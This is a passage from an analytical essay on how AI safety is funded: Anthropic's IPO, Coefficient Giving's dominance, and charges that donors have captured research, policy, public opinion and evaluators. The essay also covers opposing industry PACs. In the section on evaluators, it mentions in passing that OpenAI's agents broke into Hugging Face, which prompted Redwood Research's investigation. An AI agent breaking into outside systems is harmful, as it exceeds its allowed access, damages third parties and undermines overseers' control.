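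Little of this will reach safety groups soon. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders face restrictions for up to a year after the listing. Much of it may never go to AI safety. Olson reports that Anthropic intends to keep its safety research inside the company and to use the public benefit fund for other kinds of giving, possibly including help for workers who lose out to AI. The employees are a better prospect, since about half take part in the donation programme and each can choose a different cause.

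Berger's projection of about $40 billion a year in new philanthropy covers every cause and rests on two estimates. In a July 2026 debate, published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion and thought it reasonable that they would spend 10 percent a year. He stressed that both numbers were very uncertain. His opponent, the political theorist Rob Reich, pointed out that rich people have historically given away more like 1 to 1.5 percent a year, which would reduce the $40 billion to $4–6 billion. Reich was especially worried about donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for giving the money away. Berger replied that such funds pay out around 20 percent a year on average, though Reich noted that nobody publishes the figures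 for individual accounts.

The difference between Berger's and Reich's rates greatly affects how much the field would depend on Coefficient Giving. If 5 percent of the new money went to AI safety, Berger's rate would produce $2 billion a year, more than all the funders in Manifund's 2026 forecast combined. Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 54 to about 26 percent if existing funders kept giving the same amount. Reich's rates would produce $200–300 million, and the share would stay close to half. Berger expects new donors to defer to organisations like his "well under 50 percent" of the time, and he doesn't expect Coefficient Giving to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role".

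### More donors with the same shares

Having fifty donors protects a field less if they all own AI stock. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Austin Chen (2026), asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted passed on a 10 percent estimate from Claude, Anthropic's model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI too. If so, a crash would leave both the old donors and the new ones with less to give.

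The cap on dependence would make such a crash worse. Suppose the group with $3 million from Good Ventures gets its other $3 million from Anthropic employees, and their gifts fall by 80 percent to $600,000. The cap would then limit Good Ventures to $600,000 as well, and the group's budget would drop from $6 million to $1.2 million even if Good Ventures had lost nothing. The group would presumably abandon the cap rather than close, but it would then be as dependent on the couple as before.

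TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that in a crash, the budget for auditing AI companies would shrink just as the need for audits grew. One of Chen's commenters disagreed, saying that money for safety is worth much less if AI has stalled. The answer depends on the cause of the crash. If AI progress slows, safety groups have more time and can manage with less money. If share prices fall because competition destroys profits, or because a government shuts down one company in favour of another, the technology keeps advancing while the donors get poorer.

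The field saw a large donor's fortune disappear in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. The collapse ended a fund that people in effective altruism had expected to give hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reports that the head of an animal welfare charity told him effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, though he quotes no AI safety group on this point. Relying on several donors who hold shares in the same two companies would be a poor way to spread the risk.

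Conflicts of interest are a separate problem, and some funders have rules against them. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and no single donor dominates its pool. Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that when it invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it and Good Ventures will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither profits from companies its policy grants might affect. Anthropic's employees could partly address this problem by selling their shares once the restrictions end and giving cash. The value of a grantee's money would then no longer depend on Anthropic's share price, though the money would still come from people who work there.

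## The charge of capture and the replies

Critics of Moskovitz and Tuna say the couple's money determines what AI safety researchers study, what governments do about AI, what the public fears and how outside evaluators judge AI companies. The evidence is strongest for research, where the couple's preferences have clearly limited what some people could get paid to do. People they funded have also helped write government policy, though the policy might have been much the same without them. There is much less evidence for the charges about public opinion and evaluators.

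### Choosing people and changing minds

A donor can shift the balance of opinion in a field without persuading anyone, by funding people who already hold a particular view. Suppose 100 researchers are evenly split over whether AI could cause human extinction, and a donor pays for 40 more who already think it could. The share who think so rises from 50 percent to 64 percent, or 90 out of 140.

Defenders reply that grantees held their views before they got any money. This is often true, but it doesn't settle much. Muehlhauser, for example, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that he has believed since 2010 that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. He reached that view five years before Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant, so it didn't come from the couple's money, but their money did give him a say in who else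 got funded.

Researchers could test whether grants change recipients' views by comparing what recipients published before and after they were funded. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed one. The two groups should start with similar views, so if only the winners later moved towards the funder's position, the grant was probably the cause. No such study of AI safety grants seems to exist.

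### What researchers study

The best-known academic critics of the field work on harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"* (2022), Timnit Gebru argued that effective altruism had influenced the AI research agenda and created a race to develop harmful systems. The couple's early support for OpenAI and Anthropic fits her argument, though commercial investors later put far more money into both companies.

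*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how the AI safety community sustains itself. A student joins a campus group, reads the web forums, gets career advice from people in the community, takes a job at an AI company and reads safety papers posted on the forums. Forecasting and prize competitions spread the community's ideas further. Ahmed and colleagues therefore think it is important to understand the community's culture before accepting its claims about AI.

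However, their history gives a large role to a different donor, Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. They partly credit the fund for the community's move into the mainstream in 2022, and observe that the community was "still going strong" after the fund collapsed. The field survived the loss of one rich backer, but it still had funding from Moskovitz and Tuna.

Some of this criticism has appeared in publications that follow AI safety closely. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk, by building their own intellectual ecosystem, gave up some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks. Open Philanthropy has shown some awareness of its own influence. In a note on essays submitted to it, it wrote that it didn't want other researchers to "overanchor on these pieces". But it has also openly tried to steer research. Its *A Call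 for AI Safety Research* offered $40 million for work in areas it had chosen, and encouraged researchers to switch into the field. Researchers who accept such an offer may change topic without changing their opinions.

Within the field, the common complaint is almost the reverse of Gebru's. Some people say that Open Philanthropy has made it harder to campaign publicly for AI safety, for fear of hurting Anthropic. The person who reported this in an online discussion had heard it from a few others and gave no specific cases, so another person asked for some. A comment in a separate discussion, *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, cites the activist Holly Elmore, who has written that many effective altruist institutions won't fund public campaigns for a pause in AI development because those institutions would lose influence.

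The most direct testimony comes from a commenter who said they had seen Open Philanthropy "attempt to block or restrain" several efforts to explain AI risks to policymakers. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy would have defended this by saying the messengers were too inexperienced. They didn't name the efforts, and acknowledged that the blocking had become less severe and that some of it might have prevented harm.

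Muehlhauser replied to part of this. He thinks people who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone should argue it "loudly and repeatedly", because the main obstacle to reducing the risk is a lack of political will. But he thinks most concrete progress comes from dozens of people working for years out of public view. To show that grantees were free to criticise AI companies, he posted a colleague's list of staff and grantees doing so. Critics soon pointed out that the list included writers at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded, and he corrected it.

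The list shows that people can criticise an AI company and still get a grant, but not how many kept quiet for fear of losing one. The grantmakers' way of thinking could also explain the shortage of money for campaigns. One advocate of more political work estimated that the field's grantmaking teams had four people with an academic style of thinking for every political advocate. Such grantmakers would probably favour research papers even if they had no contact with anyone at Anthropic.

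The 2024 withdrawals are still the clearest evidence that the couple's preferences limit the field, because the donor's wishes, as well as the staff's judgement of quality, determined what Good Ventures would fund.

### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the story for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The three senators leading on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. A fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict tech companies immediately.

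The Horizon Institute for Public Service arranged these placements. It started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay people who work in government. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says it is a conflict of interest for such people to work on policies that matter to their funder.

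Horizon answers that it takes no policy positions and doesn't screen applicants for their views, and that the host office decides what a fellow works on. It has placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation.

The Examiner's most concrete example is Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Many effective altruists want to restrict China's access to such chips, but so do many national security hawks. Banks's office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

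Offices that already care about AI are also the most likely to want a fellow who understands it. They would introduce more AI bills than other offices even if the fellows had no influence on legislation. A fairer comparison would be between offices that got a fellow and offices that asked for one and didn't get one. Without that comparison, the fellowship looks like a good way to gain access, but its effect on legislation is unknown.

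### RAND and the Biden White House

The route from grants to policy is easier to follow in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. In December 2023, Politico reported that staff at RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, had helped draft it.

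Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, collected the evidence in a letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cites Politico's finding that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section with the reporting rules. Cruz adds that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress the month before. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks.

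RAND's spokesperson described its contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. But RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had told an internal meeting that its analyses had "informed" an executive action due the following week. RAND almost certainly influenced the order.

The funder's influence on RAND is much less clear. Cruz's letter contains no evidence that Open Philanthropy asked for any provision, and it wrongly calls the organisation "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Matheny had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House before the grants that Cruz lists, so they are unlikely to have shaped his views. More likely, the money paid for people and research that were ready when the White House wanted help. If so, Open Philanthropy made certain ideas easier to adopt by supporting people who already held them.

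Matheny's earlier career fits the same pattern. He was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he then brought one of the center's senior staff, Ben Buchanan, into the White House, where Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so Open Philanthropy wasn't paying for his time at the White House.

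Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule, answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and spent his whole career trying to keep America ahead of China in AI. The Examiner accepts that donors often support people who already agree with them, but notes that this still gives rich people's preferences more weight in policy debates. That is a fair objection to much of American philanthropy, but it is a weaker charge than capture. Some of the policies also didn't last. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and his administration later rescinded a rule restricting chip exports, although Anthropic had urged it to keep the controls.

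### Public opinion and the press

Weiss-Blatt, whose map of the field lists hundreds of organisations, argues that public alarm about AI is "top down" rather than grassroots. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires for Americans' distrust of AI. Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

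The poll doesn't support his conclusion. It compares two countries that differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, as well as in who funds their AI nonprofits. To blame the donors, Sacks would need to show that American opinion worsened as the donors' spending rose, or that Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than people in similar countries where the donors spend little. The gap could also come partly from causes within China. Bass, who shares Sacks's suspicion of the donors, attributes Chinese optimism to China "keeping messaging tight".

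The size of the spending doesn't support Sacks's charge either. $1 billion over a decade is about $3 per American in total, and much of it went to technical research and training that the public never saw.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Fortune another reason to doubt the charge. He said that most people who dislike AI worry about cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If the donors had bought public opinion, one would expect the public to share their fears. He also pointed out that AI developers themselves see some chance of human extinction, and that a risk doesn't become less serious because rich people believe in it.

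Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Fortune that AI has enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that the organisation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on them. This is a reasonable description of its views, but it doesn't address whether its grants have affected public opinion.

Grants for journalism are a more plausible way to do that, because they pay for what people read. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which is close to the AI safety movement, will give that sum to mainstream and independent outlets by the end of 2027. Bass claims that Tarbell shares its funders with METR and has already placed alarming articles in Time, Science and the Los Angeles Times. He doesn't show that the articles were wrong or that the editors would have rejected them from an unfunded reporter. Someone could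 test the charge by comparing how funded and unfunded reporters cover the same events in the same newspapers.

### The evaluators

Bass's most serious charge is that METR isn't free to judge Anthropic harshly, but this doesn't match METR's funding well. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article critical of the field's finances, METR's predecessor got about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but METR itself has deliberately avoided relying on any one source. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and several foundations outside the usual network.

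The article gets some numbers wrong (it gives $336 million as Coefficient Giving's total for all causes, which is far too low), but a prominent critic of Open Philanthropy has said much the same about METR. He thinks METR's caution hurt other organisations, because METR and a related group took so much of the money available from other donors that the rest became more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

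METR does have another reason to be gentle with the companies. It can test unreleased models only if their developers let it, and it might lose that access if it published a harsh report. But this incentive would apply to OpenAI as much as to Anthropic, and it would remain if Moskovitz sold every share.

Redwood Research depends far more on the couple's money. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, and it kept going by spending its reserves. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts Redwood's grant from Coefficient Giving at $36 million, about twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024. The $36 million may be one year's share of the more than $70 million Redwood is due over two years.

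Still, Redwood's funding became newsworthy because of its investigation of OpenAI, which brought Redwood in after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A donor with Anthropic shares would, if anything, gain from a harsh report on Anthropic's main rival. The conflict of interest is real, but in this case it would bias Redwood against OpenAI, while OpenAI's critics would worry about a report that was too lenient.

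The group SaferAI provides a better test because it grades Anthropic and its competitors on the same scale. SaferAI's main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big investment round, and an Anthropic researcher sits on the group's advisory board. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first but has also downgraded it three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The top ranking could reflect these ties, or Anthropic may be the best of a poor group. An evaluator with different funders would have to grade the same companies on the same criteria to settle the question.

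More disclosure would also help. SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest disclosure policy. Coefficient Giving's October 2026 policy of giving away shares from its AI investments removes one reason to favour the companies it invests in. But Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna won't name the nonprofit that received their Anthropic stake, so grantees and the public can't tell whether gains from it will pay for future grants.

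Karnofsky also has a personal tie to Anthropic through his marriage to its president, Daniela Amodei. The newsletter found no evidence that his job at Anthropic had influenced any grant, but it also found no mechanism to prevent such influence.

### The $43 billion machine and the money against it

The largest figures in the debate come from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. The summary of its 2026 report, *The $43 Billion Machine*, describes a network of donors and Anthropic insiders that has "deployed $5.9 billion" and committed another $37.8 billion.

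Neither number measures AI safety funding. Of the $5.9 billion, $3.9 billion is the total of Coefficient Giving's grants to all causes, including malaria nets. The rest of the network includes the big Democratic donors Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings. The $37.8 billion matches an estimate in *Who Funds the Watchdogs* of what Anthropic's founders would give away if they kept their promise, and that promise doesn't specify recipients.

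The group's press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, changes what the numbers mean. In it, Buzzetti says that the groups spent about $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", a description that counts malaria prevention as a left-wing cause. The summary says that 99.8 percent of the network's $611 million in political giving went to Democrats, but the press release applies that percentage to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. The summary's claim that all $135 million of Moskovitz's own political donations went to Democrats is better supported. That gives Republicans a good reason to distrust him, but it is not evidence about what his AI grants achieved.

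Nick Heer, in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, points out that the Bull Moose Project itself shares an address with, and has financial connections to, the Conservative Partnership Institute, which President Trump's former chief of staff oversees. Heer compares the report to a "red string board", the kind associated with conspiracy theorists. He also criticises the New York Post for promoting it with a quotation from the head of Build American AI without explaining who funds that group.

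Build American AI gets its money from Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation. The fund launched in August 2025 with over $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. A marketing agency working for Build American AI offered social media influencers $5,000 a video to present China's AI progress as a threat. If paying for messages is propaganda, these offers are a clearer example of it than most of what Moskovitz and Tuna fund.

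AI companies also lobby directly. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026) puts AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million. Coefficient Giving committed well over twice as much to AI that year, but much of that paid for research and training, while all the lobbying money was spent to influence the government.

Large sums for AI regulation now also come from outside Coefficient Giving. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favour safety rules. Anthropic says the policies it backs aren't for its own benefit, since they would increase scrutiny of companies like itself. The policies could still help Anthropic if smaller competitors found them harder to follow. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic's employees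 had also given more than $880,000 directly to political campaigns, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

So far, Leading the Future has achieved little with its money. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by mid-October it had spent only $28.4 million and had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after protests by OpenAI staff, which Transformer's own reporting had helped to provoke. The fund spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who favoured strict AI rules. Bores lost, but the winner then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.
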